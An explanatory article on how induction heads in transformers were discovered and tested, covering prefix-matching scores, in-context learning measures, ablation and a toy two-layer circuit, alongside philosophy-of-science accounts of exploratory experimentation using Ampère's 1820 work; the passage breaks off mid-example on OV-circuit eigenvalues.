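# How induction heads were found: systematic variation, causal claims and later tests

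## What induction heads are and what was claimed about them

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. When a text repeats something from earlier, an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic first described these heads in 2021, in a paper on the mathematics of very small transformers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then argued in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that the same heads might be behind most in-context learning, a language model's ability to use the text in front of it without any change to its weights (the numbers set by training). Both papers belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field in which researchers try to explain a network's behavior through its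 internal computations.

### Tokens, loss, layers and heads

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At every position it assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is 0.69 nats if that probability was 0.5, 2.30 nats if it was 0.1, and zero if it was 1. Differences in loss correspond to ratios of probability, so a fall of 0.4 nats, roughly the size of the effect that the 2022 paper set out to explain, means that the probability of the actual next token rose by a factor of about 1.5.

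Inside, a transformer is a stack of layers. Each position in the text has its own vector (a list of numbers), which passes up through the stack. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describe this running vector as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds to:

vector after a layer = vector before it + what the attention heads add + what the MLP layer adds

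Because the contributions add up, a researcher can take one of them out and see what changes.

An attention head moves information between positions. It forms a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position up to and including the current one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides it by the square root of the number of dimensions in these vectors. A softmax then turns the results into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average information from those positions, and adds the result to the current position. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel.

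An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms each position's vector separately, so information from earlier text can reach a position only through an attention head. Attention-only models have no MLP layers, which makes them simple enough to analyse from their weights. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in such models.

### The induction rule

Induction heads follow the rule [A][B] ... [A] → [B], meaning that if token B came after token A earlier in the text, they predict B at the next A. Olsson and colleagues give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". An induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the token that followed the first "cat", and raises the probability that "sat" comes next. Once the model has written "sat", the same step predicts "on", and so on through the rest of the sentence. The rule works for any pair of tokens that has already appeared in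 the text, even two made-up strings, on which a model that had only memorised which words tend to follow which would do badly.

An induction head has to attend to "sat" because of the token before it, but the word "sat" by itself doesn't indicate what came before. In the small models, a previous-token head in an earlier layer writes into each position which token came just before, and the induction head in a later layer matches against that information. One-layer transformers of the ordinary design therefore have no induction heads. Some authors now use "induction head" to mean the pair of heads. For example, *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, a 2026 paper, treats the induction head as a circuit of two attention layers.

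In 2021 the term was loose. Elhage and colleagues had found a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together, and they called the heads in that cluster induction heads. For the 2022 paper, Olsson and colleagues needed a definition that would also work in large models with MLP layers, where nobody could read the mechanism off the weights. They settled on behaviour. An induction head is any head that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens:

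- prefix matching: it attends to the token that came after the current token last time;
- copying: its output raises the probability of the token it attends to.

Random tokens matter because only the repetition can help a head predict them, whereas in ordinary text it might find a plausible next word in some other way. The definition also doesn't mention in-context learning, so the claim that these heads produce it is empirical and could be false. Real heads have both properties to varying degrees. Olsson and colleagues describe a continuum, with a clear subset of heads far above chance.

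### Scoring a head by hand

To score prefix matching, take n random tokens and repeat them once, so that positions n+1 to 2n hold the same tokens as positions 1 to n. Write a(t → s) for the attention weight that the head at position t puts on position s. At position n+i, the current token last occurred at position i, and the token that came after it stands at position i+1. The score is the average weight on those target positions:

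prefix-matching score = (1/n) × [a(n+1 → 2) + a(n+2 → 3) + ... + a(2n → n+1)]

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses essentially this formula with n = 50 and averages the result over 1,000 random sequences. A head that always puts all its attention on the correct token scores 1.

Suppose n is 3 and the sequence is fox, ink, oak, fox, ink, oak. The weights below are invented. Each row is a position in the second copy, its weights sum to one, and bold marks the target.

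| Current token | fox (1) | ink (2) | oak (3) | fox (4) | ink (5) | oak (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fox (4) | 0.05 | **0.80** | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | – |
| ink (5) | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.70** | 0.10 | 0.10 | – |
| oak (6) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | **0.60** | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The score is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.70. A head that spread its attention evenly would score (1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) / 3, or about 0.21, on this short sequence. With n = 50 it would score only about 0.014, so a high score is unlikely to occur by chance.

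Olsson and colleagues use four copies of a sequence of 25 random tokens. A token in the last copy has three earlier occurrences, so a perfect head scores 1 only if the attention weights on all three targets are added together. Their copying score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much of a head's direct effect on the output goes to the token it attends to.

The 2022 paper's current definition of prefix matching contradicts its own explanation. It says the head attends to earlier tokens "followed by" the current token, which would be the token before the earlier A. The next sentence says the head attends to the token that induction would suggest comes next, which is B. A September 2022 change-log entry records that "followed by" replaced "preceded by the current token", and the older wording fits the explanation. Later papers mostly follow the explanation. In *Interpretability in the Wild*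 (2022), for example, the score is the average attention to the token after the first occurrence. But *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) measures attention from the second A to the first A. The head in the table would score 0.05 on that version, so prefix-matching scores from different papers are comparable only if they use the same target token.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

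Olsson and colleagues point out that the literature uses "in-context learning" for at least two different things. The first is that a model's predictions get better, and its loss falls, as it gets further into a text. They trace this meaning to Jared Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 work on scaling laws. The second is few-shot in-context learning, which they trace to the 2020 paper by Tom Brown and colleagues that introduced GPT-3. Here the model sees a few worked examples of a task in its prompt, then has to do the next one, and is scored on how often it gets the answer right.

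The 2022 paper takes the falling-loss meaning, on the grounds that it is more general and needs no choice of tasks. Olsson and colleagues concede the drawback that it fails to isolate any specific behaviour. Their measure is the in-context learning score:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token, averaged over many texts

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls the choice of the 50th and 500th tokens "somewhat arbitrary". By the 50th token the language and type of document are clear, and the 500th is near the end of a 512-token excerpt. The paper also reports that using other positions made little difference to the comparison between models.

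The paper defines the score with both signs. Under the formula above, a model that benefits from context scores negative. In the first of the paper's arguments, the score is the 50th-token loss minus the 500th-token loss, so the same model scores positive. Yin and Steinhardt use the positive version, in which a higher score means more in-context learning, and suggest calling it "token-loss difference" to distinguish it from few-shot accuracy.

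Whatever its sign, the score measures only the difference between the losses at the two positions. A weak model with losses of 3.0 and 2.6 nats and a strong one with losses of 2.2 and 1.8 both get 0.4, though the strong model's loss is lower at both positions. This matters because Olsson and colleagues found nearly the same score in models of very different sizes.

Few-shot tasks can be further divided by where the answer comes from. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) calls a task extractive if the exact tokens of the answer appear in the prompt, and abstractive if the model has to supply them from what it learned in training. Picking the second word out of a list is extractive. Completing "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Egypt:" with "Cairo" is abstractive, and under this definition so is turning "silver" into "Silver". In the paper's experiments, removing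 MLP layers hurt performance on an abstractive task, but performance on an extractive task held up even after a large proportion of them were removed.

The distinction matters for induction heads because a head that copies literally can only promote tokens already in the text. Such a head could solve many extractive tasks on its own, but to help with "Cairo" it would have to do something looser than literal copying.

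In-context learning can mean few-shot accuracy or token-loss difference, and the two do not necessarily go together. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from 12 models and found that they depend on different heads. More recent work, such as *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), reports the two separately.

### Ablation

To find out whether a head affects either measure, researchers ablate it, which means removing its contribution from a trained model and leaving the rest unchanged. They then run the model on the same texts and record what changes. Olsson and colleagues replace the head's output with zeros and compare this to a knockout experiment in genetics. Yin and Steinhardt replace it with the head's average output, because zeros can put later layers in a state that never arises in normal use. If two heads do the same job, removing one may change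 almost nothing, so a small effect is weaker evidence that a head is unimportant than a large effect is that it matters.

### The 2022 thesis

Olsson and colleagues present what they call "preliminary and indirect evidence" for the hypothesis that induction heads might be the mechanism behind "the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers. Under this hypothesis, large models would contain circuits with the same or a similar mechanism to the ones in two-layer models. These circuits would follow a fuzzy version of the rule, [A*][B*] ... [A] → [B], where A* only resembles A and B* only resembles B. A word and its translation would be such a pair. The hypothesis therefore extends the 2021 finding from literal copying to matching by similarity, and from toy models to models with billions of parameters.

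The authors studied 34 models and made six arguments:

1. Early in training, induction heads form in the same short window in which the in-context learning score jumps (the "phase change").
2. A change of architecture that makes induction heads easier to form shifts the jump in the score along with them.
3. Ablating induction heads in small trained models greatly reduces the score.
4. Some heads in large models that pass the random-token test also translate or match abstract patterns.
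5. The weights of small models show how the heads work, and the same mechanism could plausibly do more general matching.
6. The measurements look alike from small models to large ones, which suggests that the mechanism is the same.

They then graded their own evidence, entering in each cell the strongest argument they had:

| Share of in-context learning due to induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
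|---|---|---|---|
| Some | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The thesis is in the bottom right-hand cell, which has the least evidence. The causal ratings come from ablation, and Olsson and colleagues ran no ablations on their full-scale models because the computation required grows faster than the size of the model. Of the six arguments, they rate only the coincidence in training as "medium" for that cell. They rate the architecture change as "weak", the examples as "plausibility" and the extrapolation from small models as "analogy". They call their case circumstantial and say they published partly to establish a norm of reporting such evidence before it is conclusive.

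Later descriptions omitted much of this hedging. By 2025, Yin and Steinhardt described the prevailing view as being that induction heads are the key mechanism of few-shot in-context learning. This claim is firmer than the one Olsson and colleagues made, and it concerns the sense of in-context learning that they had set aside.

### Three causal questions

To say that induction heads are "the mechanism" of in-context learning is to run together several causal claims, which need different evidence.

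Does a head contribute in a trained model? Ablation answers this fairly directly, for whichever measure the experimenter picks.

To test whether induction heads account for most of a model's in-context learning, an experimenter has to measure their share of it, and that share is well defined only if the contributions of the model's parts add up. In attention-only models they very nearly do. In models with MLP layers, heads and MLPs interact, so the drop after an ablation no longer translates cleanly into a percentage. The answer also depends on how in-context learning is measured, since induction heads may account for most of the token-loss difference but only a small part of few-shot accuracy.

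Another question is whether the head's formation causes the ability to appear during training. Ablating heads in the finished model can't settle this, because it only shows what the heads do after training. An experimenter has to change the training or the architecture and check whether the ability still appears. The answer could be yes even if the answers to the other questions are no. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, conjecture that induction heads are an early stage of function-vector heads (heads whose output carries a summary of the task), which take over the few-shot work later in training. The summary table has rows for "some" and "majority" but none for formation, although the first two of the six arguments are mostly evidence about formation.

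## What philosophers of science mean by exploratory experimentation

In exploratory experimentation, researchers systematically vary the conditions of an experiment to learn what a poorly understood effect depends on. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science thought experiments mattered mainly as tests of theories. From the 1980s on, historians and philosophers who had looked closely at laboratory work objected that experimenters also do much else, and in the 1990s some of them began writing about exploratory experimentation. The 2022 induction-head study looks like a candidate, but authors disagree about what counts as exploratory experimentation.

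The best-known account is by the historian of science Friedrich Steinle. In *Entering New Fields* (1997), he describes experiments that are not driven by a specific theory. He writes that researchers typically do them when they have no theory or, more fundamentally, no conceptual framework. He developed the account in later papers and in a book on the early electrical work of André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday.

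Lacking a theory is different from lacking a conceptual framework. In the book's introduction, *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016), Steinle distinguishes concepts, empirical laws and theories. Researchers need concepts to sort effects into electrical and magnetic ones by their observed features. An empirical law is a regularity stated in those concepts, and a theory might explain the regularity by some hidden emanation. A researcher with sound concepts can ask a precise question without a theory, but needs those concepts to state a prediction precisely enough to test it. Steinle calls periods without sound concepts "formative periods" and thinks that experiments have a special role in them.

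### Ampère's first three weeks

In July 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Ørsted announced that a wire connected to a battery makes a nearby compass needle turn. Researchers across Europe easily repeated the experiment but had great difficulty describing what they had seen.

Physicists were used to describing forces as attraction and repulsion, but this needle swung sideways. The direction depended on whether the wire ran above or below the needle and on which end of the wire was connected to which end of the battery. According to Steinle's book, early reports therefore used compass points to give the positions of the battery and the experimenter. Describing just a battery, a wire and a needle often took half a page, and the description held only for that arrangement.

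The news reached the Paris Academy of Sciences in early September. Ampère, a mathematics professor who was new to electricity and had no easy access to a laboratory, started work at once, under pressure from competitors. Steinle reconstructed those first weeks from manuscripts that earlier historians had not used, including Ampère's notes for lectures on 18 and 25 September, and concluded that Ampère had no clearly defined research program for about three weeks and made his main conceptual innovations during that time.

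Steinle offers "typical guidelines" for exploratory work rather than a strict definition. Elliott (2007), in *Varieties of Exploratory Experimentation in Nanotoxicology*, identifies four characteristics in Steinle's papers: varying the experimental conditions, looking for regularities, developing concepts and simplifying the experimental arrangement. Steinle's case studies also show experimenters separating the conditions an effect needs from those that only modify it. Ampère's work has all five of these features.

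Steinle calls "the systematic variation of experimental parameters" the most prominent characteristic of exploratory experimentation. Ampère, for example, changed the position of a magnetic needle around a wire and the direction of the wire. He also held the needle near the battery, where nobody had particular reason to expect an effect, and found that the battery acted on it as the wire did. This suggested that the battery and the wire formed one circuit, with the same thing happening throughout.

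**Indispensable and modifying conditions.** By varying conditions one at a time, an experimenter can find out which are indispensable to an effect and which only modify it. Ørsted had already found that the circuit had to be closed, that the metal of the wire made little difference, and that the effect passed through glass and wood. The earth's magnetism was harder to classify because it acts on every compass needle. In Ørsted's trials the needle came to rest between north and the position to which the wire alone would have turned it, at an angle that depended on its distance from the wire and the strength of the battery. Ampère suspected that the earth's pull modified the effect but did not help produce it.

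To check, Ampère removed the earth's influence. He mounted a needle so that it could turn only in a plane at right angles to the earth's magnetic force, which therefore could not turn it. Near a current-carrying wire, this "astatic" needle set itself at right angles to the wire. The confusing range of angles had come from the earth and the wire acting on the needle together. Elliott quotes Steinle on the general aim, which is to find arrangements "that involve only the necessary conditions for the effect in question". Such a reduced arrangement shows a regularity that a more ordinary setup would obscure.

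**If-then regularities.** Ampère reduced his observations to two general facts, each of them conditional:

- If a magnet and a wire can only turn relative to each other, then they come to rest at right angles, with the magnet's north-seeking pole to the left of the current.
- If they are already at right angles and can only move closer or further apart, then they attract when the north-seeking pole is to the left of the current and repel when it is to the right.

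**New concepts.** Those two sentences use an expression, "to the left of the current", that no one could have used in July. Ampère asked his readers to imagine a person lying along the wire, facing the needle, with the current entering at the feet and leaving at the head. "Left" means this person's left. The expression makes sense only if the current has a single direction. Ørsted had described an "electric conflict" in and around the wire. According to Blondel and Benseghir, the experiments of 1820 played a key role in forming the concept of electric current.

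If the current flows north, the needle's north-seeking pole turns west when the wire is above the needle and east when the wire is below it. In compass terms these are two separate results, and every other direction of the wire adds more. But in both cases the pole turns to the left of the imaginary person, because someone lying with their head to the north has west on their left when looking down at the needle and east on their left when looking up at it. The new concept made a short general rule possible, which Steinle considers the main achievement of the three weeks.

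### From exploring to testing

Ampère soon hypothesized that a magnet's force comes from electric currents circulating inside it. If so, two spirals of wire carrying currents should attract and repel each other like magnets, with no iron present. He reported on 25 September that they did. This experiment tested a prediction, and a failure would have counted against the hypothesis.

Hofmann (2026), in *The providential timing of scientific discovery*, follows the work to its mature form. In 1826 Ampère published a derivation of the force between two very short pieces of current-carrying wire:

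force = (i i′ ds ds′ / r²) × (sin α sin β cos γ − ½ cos α cos β)

The two current strengths are i and i′, the lengths of the pieces are ds and ds′, and the distance between them is r. The angles α, β and γ give the directions of the pieces relative to the line that joins them and to each other. When the currents run in the same direction, the bracket equals 1 for parallel pieces side by side, which attract, and −½ for pieces end to end in one line, which repel.

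Ampère based the derivation of his force law on four experiments in which the forces cancel and a movable part of the apparatus stays still. He began with a general form of the law in which the power of the distance (n) and the factor in front of the second term (k) were unknown. One of the null results implied that 2k + n = 1 and another that n = 2, so k had to be −½. An experimenter can design such a test only once the concepts and the form of the law are settled. Ampère had moved from what Steinle calls exploratory work to theory-directed work in a few weeks. Steinle elsewhere describes the two styles as ends of a spectrum and says that one researcher may switch quickly between them.

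Steinle's (2002) paper on Ampère, *Challenging Established Concepts*, opens with a remark by the immunologist Ludwik Fleck: "the newer a field of research is, the less well defined are the experiments". The Ampère case supports this, though Ampère did have theoretical beliefs. Caneva (1980) points out that he did not believe in action at a distance, and that the positivist insistence on observable facts in his published work clashed with many of his deepest convictions. Hofmann attributes Ampère's speed partly to his metaphysical ideas, along with his exploratory experiments and his position outside the dominant school of French physics. Ampère's convictions concerned the causes behind the phenomena, and he could not have used them to predict which way a needle would turn. They therefore don't undermine Steinle's claim if it is about what guided the choice of experiments, but they would refute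 a claim that Ampère had no theoretical beliefs about electricity.

### Theory that informs and theory that directs

Other philosophers have mostly worked on this point. Richard Burian published a study of the biologist Jean Brachet in the same year as Steinle's first paper. Brachet wanted to know where and when nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) were present in the cell, and how their presence correlated with the cell's activity. Beauchemin and Staley explain in *The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation* that Burian emphasized cross-checking. Brachet located a substance by several independent techniques, and when they agreed, he could be fairly sure that he was following the same substance with each, whatever function anyone later assigned to it. He already knew a good deal of chemistry, and his techniques relied on plenty of theory, so Burian's case starts from a less desperate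 situation than Ørsted's contemporaries faced in 1820.

In *Exploratory Experiments*, Franklin (2005) discusses instruments that measure many features of a system at once. A DNA microarray, for instance, compares the activity of thousands of genes in one run. A biologist who can measure only a few genes needs a hypothesis to choose them. With a microarray, measuring everything and looking for patterns can be more efficient. The instrument depends on well-established theory about how genes produce RNA and how matching strands bind, but that theory doesn't predict which genes will differ in activity between, say, healthy and diseased tissue.

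In a 2007 essay, the philosopher Kenneth Waters drew the corresponding distinction between theory-directed and theory-informed experiments. In a theory-directed experiment, researchers use a theory about the phenomenon itself to limit the range of findings they consider. The equilibrium experiments are an example, since the only question they left open was whether a part would move. In a theory-informed experiment, theory helps researchers build instruments, choose what to vary or interpret readings, but the range of possible findings stays wide. For Waters, exploratory experiments can use any amount of theory in this second way.

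This is easier to apply than a rule that forbids theory, but it leaves some cases unclear. Beauchemin and Staley report that Peter Mättig regards the absence of a theory about the target as a defining feature of exploration. They also report Koray Karaca's argument that some exploration depends on such a theory. Karaca's example is ATLAS, a large experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. ATLAS physicists use theory, including theory about the phenomena they are looking for, to decide which collision data to select. Karaca calls a procedure exploratory if it extends the experiment's range of possible outcomes, and he thinks the ATLAS selection does this.

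### How wide the category is

Elliott widened the category further. His case is a 2005 plan for finding out which manufactured nanoparticles are toxic. Toxicologists had usually found that harm increases with the mass of a substance, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles could do as much harm or more if it had a larger total surface area. Nobody knew which properties mattered, so the plan called for measuring size, shape, surface charge, crystal structure and about ten other properties, and looking for effects in many tissues.

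This resembles Ampère's variation of conditions, but Elliott finds other kinds of exploration in the same field. Researchers also explore when they work out how to make particles with reproducible properties, and when they collect very large datasets with simulations or high-throughput instruments. A whole discipline may be organised around exploratory questions, as Waters argued for classical genetics in 2004. Elliott proposes classifying exploratory work by its aim, the role of theory and how researchers vary parameters.

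Elliott also answers the objection that toxicologists may not be exploring since they plan their experiments carefully and know they are looking for harm. He replies that some of Steinle's experimenters also knew what effect they wanted, such as an electric current produced by a moving magnet. They were still exploring because they did not know what regularities governed when and how the effect would occur. On this reading, a researcher can start with a definite phenomenon, and even a measure of it, and still be doing exploratory work.

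Used this broadly, the term is less informative. Jutta Schickore complained in 2016 that the literature on exploratory experiments was "too unspecific". She argued that it described what some scientists did without explaining how such work justifies conclusions differently from ordinary theory testing. By that standard, an account of exploration should explain what justified Brachet's and Ampère's conclusions, if they were justified.

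Beauchemin and Staley respond by giving up the search for features that all exploratory experiments share. They first assemble the most plausible checklist they can from the literature: the experiment tests no prediction of a prior theory, experimenters vary its parameters, it helps to produce new concepts or other means of representation, and theory has only the roles that earlier authors allow. They then apply the list to LHC searches for signs of new physics that don't assume a particular new theory. They argue that the list either fails to separate these searches from clearly theory-driven ones or offers no answer to Schickore. Part of the difficulty is that physicists have to compare their data with what the established theory predicts to notice something new, so even the most open search involves predictions from a prior theory.

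They conclude that exploration is a context of inquiry, and that an experiment is exploratory because of its aims. The aims determine which errors would be serious, and researchers adjust their methods to avoid them. Someone testing one hypothesis can design the whole experiment around it, while someone looking for anything unexpected has to guard against false alarms from many sources. The same procedure can therefore be exploratory for one group and a test for another. Holding an astatic needle near a wire was exploration in September 1820, but in a later laboratory it might have been a check on a known law.

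If researchers' aims determine whether an experiment is exploratory, classifying it requires evidence of what they were aiming at when they chose it. Published papers are weak evidence of this because, as Steinle explains, scientists usually write up results from the viewpoint they reached at the end, with concepts they did not have at the start. Ampère's later descriptions helped to hide his exploratory phase from historians for more than a century.

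### Fruitful and poor exploration

Psychologists use "exploratory" in another sense. After many published findings failed to replicate, reformers asked researchers to register their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Under an influential 2012 proposal by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, an analysis is exploratory if the researcher thought of it after seeing the data, and it is legitimate as long as the researcher labels it exploratory.

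Feest and Devezer, in *Toward a More Accurate Notion of Exploratory Research (And Why it Matters)*, think this gets exploration wrong. They agree that researchers should disclose which analyses they planned. But calling an analysis exploratory doesn't show that it was done well. A researcher could run invalid statistical tests, report only the attractive results and still meet the disclosure requirement by calling the work exploratory. There is no reason to expect this to produce good hypotheses. They compare exploratory research to an Arctic expedition, which nobody would send out without a plan or reliable equipment.

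They describe exploration instead as a carefully planned, systematic mapping of unknown territory. Like Steinle, they expect it to happen while the concepts are still open to revision. This mapping always rests on prior assumptions, and a good explorer states them so that others can question them. Good exploration is also thorough and doesn't select only the striking results. It examines how the data were produced, because an analysis of existing data inherits every choice made in producing them. Ampère was thorough. If he had collected only the arrangements in which a needle turned, he would have learned very little about the earth's part in the effect.

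Philosophical accounts of exploratory experimentation come mostly from physics and biology, but Schiaffonati (2015) applies the concept to computing. She argues that the traditional idea of a controlled experiment does not fit some of the work researchers do there.

### Criteria

1. **No theory of the phenomenon directs the experiments.** Steinle's typical case lacks even settled concepts. Franklin and Waters allow any amount of background theory. Mättig rules out a theory of the target, and Karaca does not.
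2. **The researchers vary many conditions systematically and separate indispensable ones from modifying ones.** Steinle puts variation first. Franklin and Elliott also count measuring very many things at once.
3. **They look for regularities of the if-then kind.** Burian's correlations are close to this. Elliott's wider category includes work on techniques and instruments, which may yield no regularity.
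4. **They revise concepts or form new ones.** This is central for Steinle, while some of Elliott's varieties can do without it.
5. **They build a reduced arrangement that keeps only the necessary conditions.** Steinle treats this as frequent, and the later accounts give it little attention.
6. **Their aim is to find out what happens across a wide range of possibilities.** For Beauchemin and Staley, aims and context settle whether work is exploratory, and no checklist of features can do so alone.
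7. **The mapping is planned and thorough, and its assumptions are open to criticism.** Feest and Devezer use this to tell fruitful exploration from poor exploration, so work can be exploratory and still fail it.

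## Reading the mechanism from the weights of small models

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found induction heads in deliberately simplified models. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), they took attention-only transformers with zero, one or two layers and tried to work out, mostly from the weights, what each one computes. Only the two-layer models had induction heads.

### What a single layer computes

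The embedding matrix W_E turns a token into its starting vector. The unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax converts these raw scores into probabilities. A model with no attention layers therefore computes W_U W_E, a table with one row and one column per token. It can only learn which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

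An attention layer adds terms to this table. Because the contributions of the heads add up, Elhage and colleagues could multiply out the whole one-layer model:

logits at position t = W_U W_E x(t) + sum over heads and positions s of a(t → s) × W_U W_OV W_E x(s)

Here x(t) marks which token is at position t, and a(t → s) is the attention weight defined earlier. W_OV combines the matrices a head uses to read from the earlier position and write to the current one. The product W_U W_OV W_E is the head's OV (output-value) circuit, a table of how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every token. The QK (query-key) circuit, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, determines the attention weights. It is a table with a score for every pair of current token and earlier token.

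The QK circuit determines where a head attends, and the OV circuit determines how attending there changes the prediction. Elhage and colleagues justify treating them separately with a thought experiment in which the model runs once to record every attention weight, then runs again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

Each head in a one-layer model can only adjust the probability of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A ... B C", in which the head attends from B back to A and changes the probability of C. One circuit (QK) determines where the head attends, and a separate circuit (OV) determines how the attended token changes the prediction. This split causes visible errors. A head that raises the probability of "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also raise the probability of "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind", because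 the OV circuit promotes both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep", whichever word it attends from.

Most attention heads in one-layer models copy tokens. In the model that Elhage and colleagues examined most closely, 10 of the 12 heads significantly raised the probability of the tokens they attended to. But these heads copy a token only to places where the preceding word already makes it plausible. They cannot use what followed that word the last time it appeared.

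### Two texts that one layer cannot tell apart

Take a vocabulary of four tokens, fox, ink, jug and oak, and compare two texts:

- fox ink jug oak fox
- jug ink fox oak fox

In the first text, "ink" follows the earlier "fox", so an induction head at the last position should attend to "ink". In the second, it should attend to "oak". A head in a single standard layer computes each attention score from the current token, the earlier token and their positions. In both texts, "ink" is at position 2, "oak" is at position 4 and the current token is "fox" at position 5. Whatever its weights, the head therefore gives "ink" the same score in both texts and "oak" the same score in both, so it can't prefer "ink" in the first and "oak" in the second.

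The only difference is which token came just before "ink" and "oak", and that information has to get into the keys. Adding more heads to the same layer doesn't help, because they all read the vectors as they were before that layer. One exception arises because tokenizers often have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads in one-layer models attend from "R" back to " Ralph" and predict "alph". This looks like induction, but it works only because one token contains the whole word.

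### The two-head circuit

With a second layer, a head can read what an earlier head wrote. The earlier head's output can affect the later head's queries, its keys, or the information it moves, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition respectively. They measured each kind for every pair of heads in one two-layer model, by how strongly the later head's matrices respond to what the earlier head writes, compared with random matrices. The only substantial composition they found was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mostly to the previous token.

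They then looked at attention patterns on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* and saw that the second-layer heads often attended back to an earlier copy of the next token. To test their guess that these heads look for repeats, they ran the model on a random sequence repeated three times. The heads attended to the right places there too.

The whole circuit fits in a toy model with the four tokens above. Each position has eight slots. The first four record which token is there, in the order fox, ink, jug, oak, and the other four start empty. Position 0 holds a start marker, as in the real models, and its slots are all zero.

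In layer 1, at each position, the previous-token head puts all its attention on the position before. Its OV matrix copies the first four slots of the previous position's vector into the last four slots of the current one. The vector for "ink" in the first text then contains both "ink" and "preceded by fox".

**Layer 2, where to attend.** The induction head forms its query from the first four slots of the current position, and its keys from the last four slots of every position. Its score is 4 if the two agree and 0 if they don't. (The 4 is invented, and absorbs the usual scaling.) For the final "fox" of the first text:

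| Position | Token | Slots 1–4 | Slots 5–8 after layer 1 | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 1 | fox | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 2 | ink | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 | 4 | 0.916 |
| 3 | jug | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 4 | oak | 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | fox | 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0.017 |

The weights come from the softmax, where e⁴ is about 54.6 and 54.6 / (54.6 + 5) is 0.916. With the same weights, "oak" would get 0.916 in the second text, because there it is the token whose last four slots contain "fox".

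In layer 2, the OV circuit determines what to copy. It reads the first four slots at each attended position and adds 3 times the attention weight to the logit of the token there. "Ink" gains 3 × 0.916 = 2.75. "Fox" gains 0.10, from positions 1 and 5, while "jug" and "oak" gain 0.05 each. If the rest of the model gives the four tokens equal logits, the probability of "ink" rises from 0.25 to 0.83. If "ink" comes next, the loss falls from 1.39 nats to 0.19.

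The head's attention score for "ink" depends only on the token before it, and that earlier token has no effect on what the head copies, so the rule works for arbitrary pairs of tokens. If there is no match, a real induction head mostly attends to the start marker, where there is almost nothing to copy.

Elhage and colleagues later corrected the composition measurement that had led them to these heads. A bug had reordered a matrix product in a way that is valid for eigenvalues but not for the quantity they wanted to measure. The faulty version happened to respond very strongly to the combination of a previous-token head and an induction head, and it filtered out most other composition. The corrected diagram still shows the K-composition with the previous-token head, but also shows that two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

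### Eigenvalue tests

The toy model's matrices are small enough to see that they match and copy. A real OV circuit for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to summarise it. An eigenvector of the OV circuit is a combination of tokens. When the head attends to that combination, it adds the same combination, multiplied by the eigenvalue, to the logits. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to a group of tokens raises the logits of that group. The group might be plural words, or one word with its various capitalisations. In the toy model, all four eigenvalues of the OV circuit are 3.

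A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones, so a matrix whose eigenvalues are nearly all positive is unlikely to arise by chance. A convenient score is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is 1 if all of them are positive and near 0 for a random matrix. The score takes little compute because information passes through a head with only 64 dimensions. Since AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, a 64 × 64 matrix is enough to calculate it.

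For prefix matching, the relevant matrix is the part of the induction head's QK circuit that runs through the previous-token head:

W = W_Eᵀ × W_QK (induction head) × W_OV (previous-token head) × W_E

When an attention head reads its keys from the output of a previous-token head, its QK circuit can be written as a matrix of attention scores, with an entry for each pair of current token and token before the attended position. Positive eigenvalues mean that the score tends to be high when the two tokens are the same. When Elhage and colleagues plotted their heads by the eigenvalues of this matrix and of the OV circuit, which determines how the attended token affects the output, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner where both are positive.

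There are two problems with this evidence. Positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. For a vocabulary of two tokens, consider this OV circuit:

| | attending to fox | attending to oak |
|---|---|---|
| change in logit of fox | 4 | 3 |
| change in logit of oak | −2 | −1 |

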